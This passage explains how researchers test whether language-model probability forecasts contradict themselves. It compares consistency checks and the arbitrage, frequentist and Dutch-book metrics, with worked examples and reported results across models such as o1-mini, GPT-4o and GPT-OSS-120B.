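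Later work has used stricter filters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), model-based verifiers rate each question as "bad", "meh", "good" or "great", and only questions rated "great" for both quality and lack of ambiguity pass. This should produce better base questions, but the verifiers rate each question separately, so a tester would still have to check the relations between them.

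FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* uses ordinary questions instead of combined ones. A reviewing model reads the forecasts and looks for conflicts with common sense. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These answers pass the consequence check, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria. The reviewing model revises the forecasts, and the size of its revisions is the measure of inconsistency.

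This can find problems that no logical check would detect, but it depends on the reviewing model's judgment. A disagreement with the reviewer might be the reviewer's mistake, whereas a logical violation proves that something is wrong with the answers or the questions. The reviewer also made clerical errors in eight revisions, where it recorded a different number from the one it had reached in its reasoning, usually just that number's first digit. FutureSearch had to correct these errors.

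### Events whose logic is known in advance

Andrews and Sarkar avoid faulty tuples by asking about ranges of stock returns. They show a model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and ask about the next day's return on the same scale. The return falls into one of four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1.

The 14 events are these four ranges, the six combinations of two and the four combinations of three. A fixed template produces every question, so no model is needed to write negations or merge two sets of criteria. If the model gives a 20% chance that the return falls below −1 and a 75% chance that it does not, no hidden deadline or default rule can explain why the two add up to only 95%.

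The main sample has 100 stock-days, each pairing one stock with one date. The researchers drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each. The period begins just after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight OpenAI model they used for most of their experiments, so its training data is unlikely to include the outcomes. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including 345,500 from GPT-OSS-120B. Each of the other 14 models answered the basic set of 1,400 questions once.

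Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. Its answers were between three and four times as incoherent as those about the next day, but no worse at ten years than at two. The long-range questions had longer instructions, including one to assume that the stock would still be listed, so the time horizon may not explain the difference.

This rigor makes the test less realistic. People who consult a forecaster about a war or an election rarely provide a table of 60 numbers and ask about ranges of standard deviations. In the basic version, the model does not know which company it is forecasting. It has no news to interpret, no vague wording to resolve and little reason to consider causes. Andrews and Sarkar point out that prediction markets offer similar contracts on stock returns, but acknowledge that their results may not carry over to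 other subjects.

Paleka and colleagues' tests use realistic questions, but a failure may result from a flaw in the questions rather than in the model. Andrews and Sarkar's design rules out that explanation, but its results may be a poor guide to how the model handles realistic questions.

### How the way of asking changes the result

The logical relations between the stock questions are fixed, so Andrews and Sarkar could vary how they asked the questions and attribute any difference in coherence to that. In their baseline, they put each question to GPT-OSS-120B in a separate session, as if different users had asked. They measure incoherence by the Dutch-book profit, the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which averaged about 0.2 cents in the baseline.

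| Change to the baseline | Effect on the Dutch-book profit |
|---|---|
| State how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Instruct the model to count them itself and start from the result | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
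| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average five answers to each question before testing | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks, up to about tenfold |

Supplying counts of past returns and telling the model to count them had different results, although both point it to the same information. This is probably because a model told to count has to do so again in every session. If it finds 9 returns in a range in one session and 11 in another, it starts from different estimates, and its answers may contradict each other. When the researchers supply the counts, every session starts from the same figures.

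A similar explanation may apply to the headline. The model has to decide separately in each session what the headline means for the stock. It might treat the headline as good news when estimating the chance of a large rise and as unimportant when estimating the chance of any other result. More information can therefore make the answers less coherent even if it makes some of them more accurate.

Smaller changes to the prompt also affected coherence. Answers about each stock on its own became less coherent when the prompt showed the returns of two stocks. Forecasts for the next day were more coherent when the introduction asked the model to think about the next three days than when it mentioned only two. Andrews and Sarkar don't explain this, and it is hard to think of an explanation related to the stock.

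#### Asking questions together

The model's answers clearly contradicted each other when it was asked about the events in separate queries. Asking about all 14 events in one query nearly eliminated the contradictions, leaving only about as much inconsistency as rounding alone would produce. Pairing events that were not closely related made the answers less coherent, so the improvement does not come simply from having more questions in the prompt. The model seems to benefit from seeing how the events fit together. When all 14 are in the same query, it only has to choose four probabilities that add up to 100% and sum the relevant ones for each of the other ten events.

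A tester has to decide whether to put related questions to the model in one chat or in separate chats, because the two methods measure different abilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks for the same probabilities both ways and describes coherence within one chat as the weaker requirement. A model can meet it by making its later answers fit the earlier ones. Coherence across separate chats is harder because the model cannot see its other answers and adjust to them.

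Separate queries are also closer to ordinary use. Someone who asks about one event rarely lists all the related ones, and two people who ask related questions do not share a session. But the results suggest a remedy for users who know which events are related, which is to ask about them in the same query. For example, a user who wants the chance that a project finishes on time could also ask for the chance of a delay.

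#### Irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar also added one of seven short notes from the supposed user. At least six of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, including one saying that the user had drunk coffee that morning and another saying that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Coherence fell most with a note expressing optimism and with one in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

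Every query in a set included the same note, so the model had the same information for each event. The 70% remark can still cause contradictions because it can shift every answer in the same direction. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event 30% and its complement 70%. If the remark raises the first answer to 40% and leaves the second unchanged, the two add up to 110%.

The optimistic note is less clearly irrelevant, since a user might have a good reason for optimism. But a forecaster that took it as evidence should increase its probabilities for a rise and reduce those for a fall by the same total amount, so its answers would still be consistent with one another.

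#### Random variation

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so some contradictions could be due to chance. Suppose a model's answers to a question and its negation average 60% and 40% but vary by a few points each time. A single pair might add up to 105%, but with enough repetitions the averages would add up to about 100%. If the answers average 60% and 50%, repeating the questions won't remove the contradiction.

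Averaging five answers to each stock question improved coherence only modestly, mainly because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. Asking the same questions again would therefore not remove most of its contradictions.

This may not hold for other models or for questions that require more judgment. A forecaster that searches the web might find different articles each time, and a tester who asks each question only once can't distinguish the resulting variation from a lasting contradiction. *Beyond Calibration* controls for this variation and still finds a difference between two models' violations.

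The same work shows that the result can depend on how the tester obtains the probability. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the researchers either calculated the probability from the chances the model assigned to the first token (word or word fragment) of its answer or had it state a probability in words. On the same questions, the average violation of the negation rule was 0.293 with the first method and 0.122 with the second.

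A consistency score therefore depends on both the model and how it is asked, so it is risky to compare scores from studies that used different prompts. Even the ranking within a single study might change with another prompt. Andrews and Sarkar tried these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that the order of the 15 models would stay the same. A tester who wants to know how a forecaster will behave in practice should test it with the prompt, tools and grouping of questions that its users will use.

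## Measuring the size of a contradiction

Language models rarely satisfy a consistency check exactly. A forecaster that gives a candidate a 48% chance of winning in one session and 50% in another has contradicted itself, but too slightly to justify discarding it. A tester who only counted failures would treat it the same as a forecaster that answered 48% and 95%. To compare forecasters, the tester therefore needs to measure how large their contradictions are.

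The simplest measure is how far the answers are from meeting the condition. Fluri and colleagues mostly used measures of this kind, a different one for each check. Paleka and colleagues object that contradictions of the same size by such a measure can differ in seriousness. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, while another gives 89% and 1%. Both totals are 10 percentage points away from 100%. But the first forecaster's answers imply that the chance of the event not happening is either 50% or 60%, while the second's imply that it is either 11% or 1%, an elevenfold difference.

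Whether a contradiction between 1% and 11% is worse than one between 50% and 60% depends on what the forecast is for. If someone wants $1,000 of insurance against the event not happening, the fair price is $10 or $110 in the first case and $500 or $600 in the second, so both contradictions leave it uncertain by $100. For someone deciding whether a risk is small enough to ignore, the contradiction between 1% and 11% is much worse.

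Misses on different checks also have no common scale. A negation check adds two answers and a double conditional check multiplies three, so a 10-point miss may not be equally serious on both. Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage and frequentist metrics each apply one principle to every check, and both score the pair 89% and 1% as the larger contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar's Dutch-book profit also works for any logical relation, but it gives the two pairs the same score.

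### The arbitrage metric

A trader who can buy and sell at fixed prices can make unlimited profit from any contradiction. If one pair of tickets brings a guaranteed profit of 20 cents, a hundred pairs bring $20. The total profit then shows only that a contradiction exists, not how large it is. Paleka and colleagues keep the profit finite by letting the prices move against the trader.

They imagine a logarithmic market maker, a kind of automatic dealer based on work by the economist Robin Hanson. The dealer opens a market on each question at the forecaster's probability, F. The trader may move the price to any other value, p, and settles with the dealer when the question resolves. The trader earns:

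log p − log F, if the answer is yes

log(1 − p) − log(1 − F), if the answer is no

The logarithms are natural and the amounts are in dollars. A trader who moves a price from 50% to 60% earns 18 cents if the answer is yes and loses 22 cents if it is no, so the move is worthwhile only if the trader thinks the chance of a yes is above 55%. Moving the price from 50% to 90% earns 59 cents if the answer is yes but loses $1.61 if it is no. Because large moves are risky, even a trader who has found a contradiction will stop moving the prices at some point.

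On a single question, any trade can lose money. If the answers to several related questions contradict each other, the trader can combine trades so that the gains exceed the losses in every case. The arbitrage metric, V, is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee:

V = max over new prices p₁, …, pₙ of [min over possible outcomes of (total earnings on the n questions)]

The possible outcomes are the combinations of yes and no that the logical relation allows. For each set of new prices, the tester finds the outcome that is worst for the trader, then chooses the prices whose worst outcome is best for the trader. If the answers are consistent, the trader can do no better than leave the prices alone, and V is zero.

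The trader's earnings also equal the difference in logarithmic score between the new prices and the original forecasts. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, defined as the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Revealed Rationality* therefore describes the metric as how much an adversary could be sure of improving the forecasts, even in the worst case.

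#### The formula for negation

Let F(x) be the forecaster's probability for an event and F(¬x) its probability for the negation. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, because if they didn't add up to 100%, the trader could still make a guaranteed profit.

If the event happens, the original question resolves yes and its negation resolves no. The trader earns log p − log F(x) on the original question and log p − log(1 − F(¬x)) on the negation, which makes a total of:

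2 log p − log[F(x)(1 − F(¬x))]

If the event does not happen, the same reasoning gives:

2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − F(x))F(¬x)]

A higher p raises the total if the event happens and lowers it if it does not, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two totals are equal. Write a for √(F(x)(1 − F(¬x))) and b for √((1 − F(x))F(¬x)). The totals are equal when p/a = (1 − p)/b, which gives p = a/(a + b). Both totals are then −2 log(a + b), so:

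V = −2 log(√(F(x)(1 − F(¬x))) + √((1 − F(x))F(¬x)))

For a forecaster that answers 60% to both questions, each square root is √0.24, or about 0.490, and V = −2 log 0.980 ≈ 0.041. The trader moves both prices to 50%. One question always resolves yes, which costs the trader 18.2 cents, and the other no, which earns 22.3 cents, so the trader makes a certain profit of 4.1 cents.

The same formula gives about 0.010 for answers of 50% and 60%, and about 0.057 for 89% and 1%. By the arbitrage metric, 89% and 1% are therefore more than five times as bad as 50% and 60%. They are also worse than the two 60% answers, even though those miss the required total by twice as much.

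For small contradictions around the same probabilities, V is roughly proportional to the square of the miss. Answers of 50% and 51% score about 0.0001, while answers of 50% and 60%, a miss ten times as large, score about a hundred times as much.

#### Repaired probabilities

The prices at which the trader stops are consistent with one another, so the calculation also produces a repaired set of probabilities. For a paraphrase, the formula is the same as for negation, with the probability for the reworded question, F(x′), in place of 1 − F(¬x). The repaired probability satisfies:

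log(p/(1 − p)) = ½ [log(F(x)/(1 − F(x))) + log(F(x′)/(1 − F(x′)))]

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. The repaired probability is therefore the one whose log-odds are the average of the two answers' log-odds. In Paleka and colleagues' example, a forecaster gives 70% to a question and 40% to its paraphrase. The odds are 7/3 and 2/3, and averaging their logarithms gives odds of √(7/3 × 2/3) ≈ 1.25, or a probability of 55.5%. At this price the trader is sure of 9.5 cents. Moving both prices to the ordinary average, 55%, would guarantee only 7.7 cents.

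The two kinds of average are further apart when one answer is extreme. For answers of 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, while the log-odds average is about 9%. The result depends only on the market maker's rule, not on any information about the event. If the 50% was right and the 1% was a mistake, 9% is a worse forecast than 25.5%.

#### Conditional questions

For the conditional check, the trader bets on three questions: whether A happens, whether B happens if A does, and whether both happen. If A does not happen, the question about B is void and the trader earns nothing on it. Paleka and colleagues derive:

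V = −2 log(√(F(A) F(B|A) F(A and B)) + √((1 − F(A) F(B|A))(1 − F(A and B))))

Suppose the forecaster gives 50% to A, 50% to B given A, and 40% to both happening. The first two answers imply only a 25% chance of both happening. The square roots are √0.1 ≈ 0.316 and √0.45 ≈ 0.671, which add up to 0.987, so V is about 0.026.

This formula is the paraphrase formula applied to two estimates of "A and B", the implied 25% and the stated 40%. Paleka and colleagues remark that it does not reduce to a comparison of two estimates of A. The repaired probability that both events happen is 32.0%, the log-odds average of 25% and 40%. The trader also moves A to 54.7% and B given A to 58.6%, whose product is 32.0%. The trader earns 2.6 cents whether both events happen, only A happens, or A does not happen.

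The formulas for the other seven checks are too complicated to derive by hand, so the researchers calculate V numerically. Their program starts with the forecaster's probabilities as prices and gradually moves them so that the trader's earnings rise equally in every possible outcome. It stops when the prices are consistent.

#### The threshold

Paleka and colleagues count a tuple as a failure if V is at least 0.01. They acknowledge that they had to choose some cutoff, and chose this one to match a forecaster that gives the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election.

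The threshold corresponds to different numbers of percentage points at different probabilities. Answers of 50% and 59% to a question and its negation add up to nine points too many, but they score 0.008 and pass. Answers of 1% and 4% to a question and its paraphrase fail, although they differ by only three points. Answers of 0.1% and 1% pass with a score of about 0.005, even though one is ten times the other. A tester who counts only failures could therefore overlook serious contradictions about very rare disasters.

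V also depends on the number of questions. The earlier and-or example, with answers of 50% and 30% for the two events, 60% for "or" and 10% for "and", is off by 10 points. An error of that size is enough to fail the negation check with answers of 50% and 60%, but here V is only about 0.006, because the repair spreads the correction over four answers instead of two, so each moves less.

### The frequentist metric

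Paleka and colleagues' other measure compares a contradiction with the random error that even a very good forecaster might make. They imagine a forecaster that answers a question by running an excellent simulator of the world n times and reporting the share of runs in which the event happens. If the true probability is T, the forecaster's answers vary around T with a standard deviation of √(T(1 − T)/n). For an event with a 50% chance and 400 runs, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points.

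If this forecaster uses fresh runs for each question, it will sometimes give 52% to an event and 51% to its negation. Its model of the world is still coherent, and the extra three points are sampling noise. On this view, a contradiction counts against a real forecaster when it is too large for such noise to plausibly explain.

For negation, the true probabilities add up to 1, so the miss, F(x) + F(¬x) − 1, is the sum of two independent errors. The variance of the sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances. Dividing the miss by its standard deviation would give the number of standard deviations by which the answers are off. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researchers substitute the forecaster's own answers. They also leave n out of the score, and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero when a forecaster answers 0% and 0%, or 100% and 100%.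 The result is:

v = |F(x) + F(¬x) − 1| / √(F(x)(1 − F(x)) + F(¬x)(1 − F(¬x)) + 0.001)

For two answers of 60%, this is 0.2/√0.481, or about 0.29.

The threshold depends on the number of runs, n. With n = 400, one standard deviation is a score of 1/√400 = 0.05. About 99% of normally distributed errors fall within 2.58 standard deviations, so the threshold is 2.58 × 0.05 = 0.129. Answers of 50% and 59% score 0.128 and just pass, while 50% and 60% score 0.143 and fail. The two 60% answers score nearly six standard deviations from zero.

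This threshold rests on a choice as arbitrary as the cutoff of 0.01, though it looks more principled. The researchers chose 400 runs to bring the threshold close to the one for the arbitrage metric on simple examples, not by estimating how noisy any model is. With 100 runs the threshold would be 0.258, and answers of 50% and 60% would pass. Each forecaster's actual noise may be very different, and the researchers leave estimating it to future work. A model that gives the same answer every time has no random error, but the threshold still allows for some.

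For the conditional check, the researchers work out how errors in the answers affect the product F(A) × F(B|A). If F(B|A) is 50%, an error of two points in F(A) moves the product by only one. Allowing for this, the variance of the miss is proportional to:

F(B|A)² F(A)(1 − F(A)) + F(A)² F(B|A)(1 − F(B|A)) + F(A and B)(1 − F(A and B))

With answers of 50%, 50% and 40%, the miss is 0.15 and the square root of this expression, with the same constant added, is about 0.605. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of 0.25, well above the threshold. For checks that allow a range of answers, the score is zero inside the range. Outside it, the score is based on how far the answer is past the limit.

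For small contradictions on checks that only add probabilities, the arbitrage metric is about half the square of the frequentist metric. For example, answers of 50% and 60% have a frequentist score of 0.143 and an arbitrage score of 0.010, which is about half of 0.143 squared. The two metrics therefore usually rank small contradictions in the same order, but the arbitrage metric gives much more weight to the larger ones.

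### The Dutch-book profit

Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and limit the size of the trader's bets instead. They use an incidence matrix, M, with one row for each event and one column for each atom. The entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if atom j is part of event i and 0 otherwise.

Let Fᵢ be the forecaster's probability for event i, and bᵢ the trader's stake on it. The stake is the amount that the ticket pays if the event happens, so the ticket costs bᵢFᵢ. A negative stake means that the trader sells the ticket instead of buying it. If atom j occurs, the trader's net gain on event i is bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − Fᵢ). The Dutch-book profit is:

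max over stakes b₁, …, bₙ of [min over atoms j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − Fᵢ)], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The constraint limits the total stakes, bought and sold, to $1. Because every gain is proportional to a stake, linear programming can find the best stakes exactly.

When a forecaster gives 60% to both an event and its negation, the trader sells half a ticket on each. The trader collects 30 cents for each half and pays out 50 cents whatever happens, so the Dutch-book profit is 0.10.

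#### The same number as a distance

Every linear program has a counterpart, its dual, with the same solution. Here the dual asks for the coherent forecast that is closest to the forecaster's answers, and it measures closeness by the largest change to any single answer:

min over coherent forecasts G of [max over events i of |Gᵢ − Fᵢ|]

Two answers of 60% become coherent if each falls by 10 points, so the distance is 0.10, the same as the profit. If only one answer changed, it would have to fall by 20 points.

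If outcomes follow the probabilities of a coherent forecast G, the trader's average gain is Σᵢ bᵢ(Gᵢ − Fᵢ). With a total stake of $1, this gain cannot exceed the largest gap between G and the forecaster's answers. The trader's guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average gain, so it cannot exceed that gap either. This holds for every coherent G, so the closest one sets the tightest limit. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, shows that the trader can always reach this limit, which proves the equality.

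#### An example with stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the calculation with the incoherent stock forecast described earlier. The model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two separate ranges of returns but 81.67% to the two ranges combined, which is 3.34 percentage points more than the sum of the first two probabilities.

The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the separate ranges, for 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range, for 27.22 cents. If the return falls in either of the separate ranges, the trader receives a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. If it falls elsewhere, nobody pays anything. The trader keeps 1.11 cents in every case and cannot increase this by using any of the other 11 events in the set.

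The dual gives the same figure. Raising the two separate probabilities by 1.11 points and lowering the combined one by the same amount gives 41.11%, 39.44% and 80.56%, which are consistent up to rounding.

Andrews and Sarkar single out these answers as particularly incoherent, and they violate the condition of the "but" check. However, the answers would score only about 0.0009 on the arbitrage metric and 0.04 on the frequentist metric, so they would pass under both of Paleka and colleagues' thresholds.

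The Dutch-book profit can detect such small contradictions because Andrews and Sarkar ask for answers to four decimal places. Rounding then moves each answer by at most 0.00005 and, by the dual, adds at most that much to the profit. If the model had answered in whole percentages, rounding alone could have produced a profit of up to 0.005, more than twice GPT-OSS-120B's baseline average of about 0.002. Andrews and Sarkar set no threshold and mainly report average profits.

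### The three measures on the same answers

The table compares the measures on several pairs of answers to a question and its negation.

| Answers | Miss in percentage points | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric | Dutch-book profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 60% | 10 | 0.010 | 0.14 | 0.050 |
| 60%, 60% | 20 | 0.041 | 0.29 | 0.100 |
| 89%, 1% | 10 | 0.057 | 0.30 | 0.050 |
| 1%, 96% | 3 | 0.010 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
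| 0.1%, 99% | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.0045 |
| 90%, 90% | 80 | 1.022 | 1.88 | 0.400 |

For a single negation pair, the Dutch-book profit is always half the miss, whether the probabilities are close to 50% or to 0%. The profit is therefore the same for 89% and 1% as for 50% and 60%. Under the other two measures, 1% and 96% score about the same as 50% and 60%, although the miss is less than a third as large.

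The arbitrage metric is also a distance to the closest coherent forecast, but it measures distance differently. When none of the questions is conditional, the minimax theorem shows that V is the smallest possible total of the relative entropies between the repaired probabilities and the original ones. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Moving an answer from 50% to 55% adds 0.005 to this total and moving one from 1% to 6% adds 0.059, although both count as changes of 0.05 in the Dutch-book profit.

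The Dutch-book profit suits decisions in which a percentage point is worth the same at any probability, as it is to someone buying $1,000 of insurance. The arbitrage metric is better for a tester who wants to penalize errors about unlikely events, but it has no upper limit, while the Dutch-book profit cannot exceed 1. A forecaster that gives 0.1% to a question and 99% to its paraphrase has an arbitrage score of about 4, roughly as much as 400 tuples at the failure threshold combined.

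#### Which events the tester asks about

A Dutch-book profit depends on the set of events tested. Adding questions can only increase it or leave it unchanged, because the trader can ignore the new tickets. In the earlier example of three parties that might join a government, the profit is zero when any two of them are tested, but 0.033 per dollar staked when all six answers are used. A model tested on 30 events may therefore look less coherent than one tested on 14 only because the trader had more opportunities. Andrews and Sarkar compare sets with the same number of events when they want to isolate the effect of closer logical links.

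The arbitrage metric depends on the questions too. Its formula would work for larger sets, but Paleka and colleagues chose short tuples, which limits the contradictions it can find. They average over many tuples, so adding another type of check can raise or lower the overall score.

#### How scores add up

Suppose a forecaster answers 60% and 60% about one election, and 60% and 60% about a second, unrelated election. The arbitrage profits are in the same unit, so the tester can add them, and the total is 0.082, twice the figure for one election. The Dutch-book profit for all four answers together is 0.10, the same as for one election, because the trader has only $1 to stake and gains nothing by dividing it between two equally good opportunities. If the answers about the second election were perfectly consistent, the Dutch-book profit would still be 0.10.

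When Andrews and Sarkar tested two stocks at once, combining the questions about each without adding any that linked the two, the profit was the larger of the two separate profits. The profit measures the worst exploitable contradiction in a set and gives little information about how many others there are.

This comes from the limit on the total stake. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) compares it with limiting the stake on each event separately. The guaranteed profit then equals the smallest weighted average change that makes the answers coherent, instead of the smallest possible maximum change to any one answer. With equal weights on the four answers, the profit is 0.10 if the forecaster contradicts itself about both elections and 0.05 if it does so about only one. The measured size of a contradiction therefore depends on how stakes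 are limited as well as on the forecaster's answers.

Kato also shows that scores for parts of a set do not add up to the score for the whole. Neither an answer of 80% to "A?" nor one of 80% to "not A?" is a contradiction by itself, but together they give a profit of 0.30. Adding up the scores of separate tuples can also count one mistake several times. If a forecaster is wrong about a base question that appears in a negation tuple, a paraphrase tuple and a consequence tuple, it may lose points in all three.

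#### What an average hides

The metrics differ in how much weight their averages give to large contradictions. If a model answers nine negation tuples with 50% and 60% and a tenth with 90% and 90%, the tenth accounts for 47% of the total Dutch-book profit, 59% of the total frequentist score and 92% of the total arbitrage score. A poor average arbitrage score may therefore come from many moderate contradictions or only a few extreme ones, so the average is more useful alongside the share of tuples that fail.

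Random errors also raise the averages, because none of the measures can be negative. An error that makes two answers add up to 103% does not cancel one that makes another pair add up to 97%. Even the imagined forecaster with 400 runs of a simulator would have an average frequentist score of about 0.04 on the negation check. For the Dutch-book profit, a tester can reduce this effect by averaging a model's repeated answers before calculating the profit. This never gives a higher figure than averaging the profits calculated from each set of answers.

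Averages from different measures cannot be compared. On negation tuples built from the forecasting websites' questions, o1-mini averaged 0.07 on Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric and 0.26 on their frequentist metric, for the same answers. Paleka and colleagues regard only the failure rates as comparable, because they set the two thresholds to agree on a simple case. The failure rates are close for negation, at 58% and 61%. They differ more for the "but" check on the same group of questions, where o1-mini failed 60% of the tuples by the arbitrage metric and 79% by the frequentist metric.

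Comparisons between the two studies are even less reliable, because their formulas, questions and prompts all differ. Over all ten checks, o1-mini's average arbitrage score was 0.06, about 30 times GPT-OSS-120B's average Dutch-book profit of 0.002, but this does not show that o1-mini is 30 times less consistent.

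## How inconsistent language models are

Studies of consistency use different questions and measures, so the published figures do not form a single trend. Within a study, larger and newer models are usually more consistent. But even a good model can contradict itself anywhere from almost never to about half the time, depending on the questions and how the tester asks them.

### The first tests

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, which they expanded into 1,220 variants. They asked each question several times and used the median answer, which reduces random variation. They scored every violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

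| Check | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For negation, a strong violation means the two probabilities add up to more than 120% or less than 80%. For monotonicity, the models forecast a quantity for five years between 2025 and 2040, and the score depends on how far the forecasts are from the right order. Swapping the forecasts for two neighboring years results in a score of only 0.05, so about a sixth of GPT-4's series were badly out of order.

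GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except Bayes' rule. The high failure rates on Bayes' rule are partly due to how that check is scored. Its score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over four percentage points counts as a strong violation. On negation, GPT-4 missed by 10 points on average, so many more of its negation pairs would probably have failed under a four-point limit.

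Random variation explains only a small part of these results. The researchers measured it by asking the same question four times in identical words, and it accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations on the paraphrase check.

These models are now several generations old. So are the four that Zhu and Griffiths tested for *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. The questions covered 24 pairs of events in 2025, half about English weather and half about politics and society. For the pair "rainy" and "cold", for example, the models gave separate probabilities for each event and for combinations such as "rainy or cold".

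The errors had the same pattern as people's, growing with the imbalance between an equation's positive and negative terms. A model of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler predicts this. It assumes that a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and then pulls the result toward 50%. If θ is the person's underlying probability and β is the strength of the pull, the average answer is:

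N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so an underlying 5% becomes 14%, while 50% stays at 50%. The underlying probabilities are coherent, so they cancel out of any equation that should equal zero, leaving an error of 0.1 for each positive term without a matching negative one. The probabilities of "A" and "B but not A" would therefore add up to 10 percentage points more than the probability of "A or B".

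The models' repeated answers to the same question also varied in the way people's do, most for probabilities near 50% and least near 0% and 100%. In both model families, the larger model's answers were less incoherent and varied less. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that the likeness to people comes from training models to predict the next word. A rival theory, in which people make random counting errors, fits the results about as well.

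### Ten checks on o1-mini

Paleka and colleagues published full results for OpenAI's o1-mini, which they described as one of the best reasoning models of its time. The table gives the share of tuples that o1-mini failed, both for questions from forecasting websites and for questions written from news articles. The last column is for GPT-4o on a separate set of questions about events up to 2028. A tuple counts as failed if its arbitrage score is at least 0.01, roughly the score for answering 50% to a question and 60% to its negation.

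| Check | o1-mini, website questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, questions to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

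The consequence and "and" checks have the lowest failure rates, probably because they accept a range of answers. The "or" check accepts a range too, but o1-mini failed it twice as often as the "and" check, possibly because the model gives low probabilities to long questions that combine two events. A low answer usually passes the "and" check, since "A and B" can have a probability of 0% unless the probabilities of A and B add up to more than 100%. The same answer can fail the "or" check, because "A or B" must be at least as likely as the likelier of the two events.

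A pull toward 50% can't explain most of the failures in the first four rows. It cancels out in the negation, paraphrase and and-or checks, yet o1-mini failed each of them more than half the time. The model's answers to related questions must also have differed in less systematic ways. Badly written tuples may have caused some of the failures.

A model's failure rate depends on the questions as well as the logical relation being checked. The model o1-mini failed the conditional check on 41% of the tuples from forecasting websites and 66% of those from news articles, so each rate describes the model only on that set of questions.

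### Two recent studies that seem to disagree

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes events from prediction markets and asks models for the probability of each possible outcome. They scored 21 models and model settings on two kinds of consistency.

The mutually exclusive score covers events with exactly one winner, such as a basketball championship. It is the share of events for which the model's probabilities add up to 100%, within a small tolerance. Every model scored between 99.3% and 99.6%.

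The logical chain score covers nested outcomes. For example, Bitcoin can't be more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. The score is the average share of neighboring pairs of outcomes that the model puts in the right order. It ranged from 90.1% for Grok-3-Mini to 99.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and most models scored above 97%. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the models have "mature logical reasoning skills".

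A year later, Andrews and Sarkar found contradictions in all 15 models they tested on ranges of next-day stock returns. The models included several from 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average Dutch-book profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the least that the most-changed answer must move to make all the answers coherent. For a typical stock, at least one of Mistral Small's answers would therefore have to change by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in profit excluded zero in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, so most of the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

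The disagreement is smaller for nested outcomes. GPT-4o had a logical chain score of 93.0%, so it put about 7% of neighboring pairs of outcomes in the wrong order. It also failed 7% of Paleka and colleagues' consequence checks on questions running to 2028, although that test ignores small violations. Models seem fairly good at handling nested outcomes in both settings. The main disagreement is over probabilities that should add up to a fixed total, where Prophet Arena's models almost never failed but GPT-4o failed about half its negation checks.

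#### Asking together and asking separately

With Prophet Arena's standard prompt, the model gets a list of all an event's outcomes and gives all their probabilities in one answer, so it can use the numbers it has already written to make the total 100%. Andrews and Sarkar, like Paleka and colleagues, ask about each event in a separate session, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

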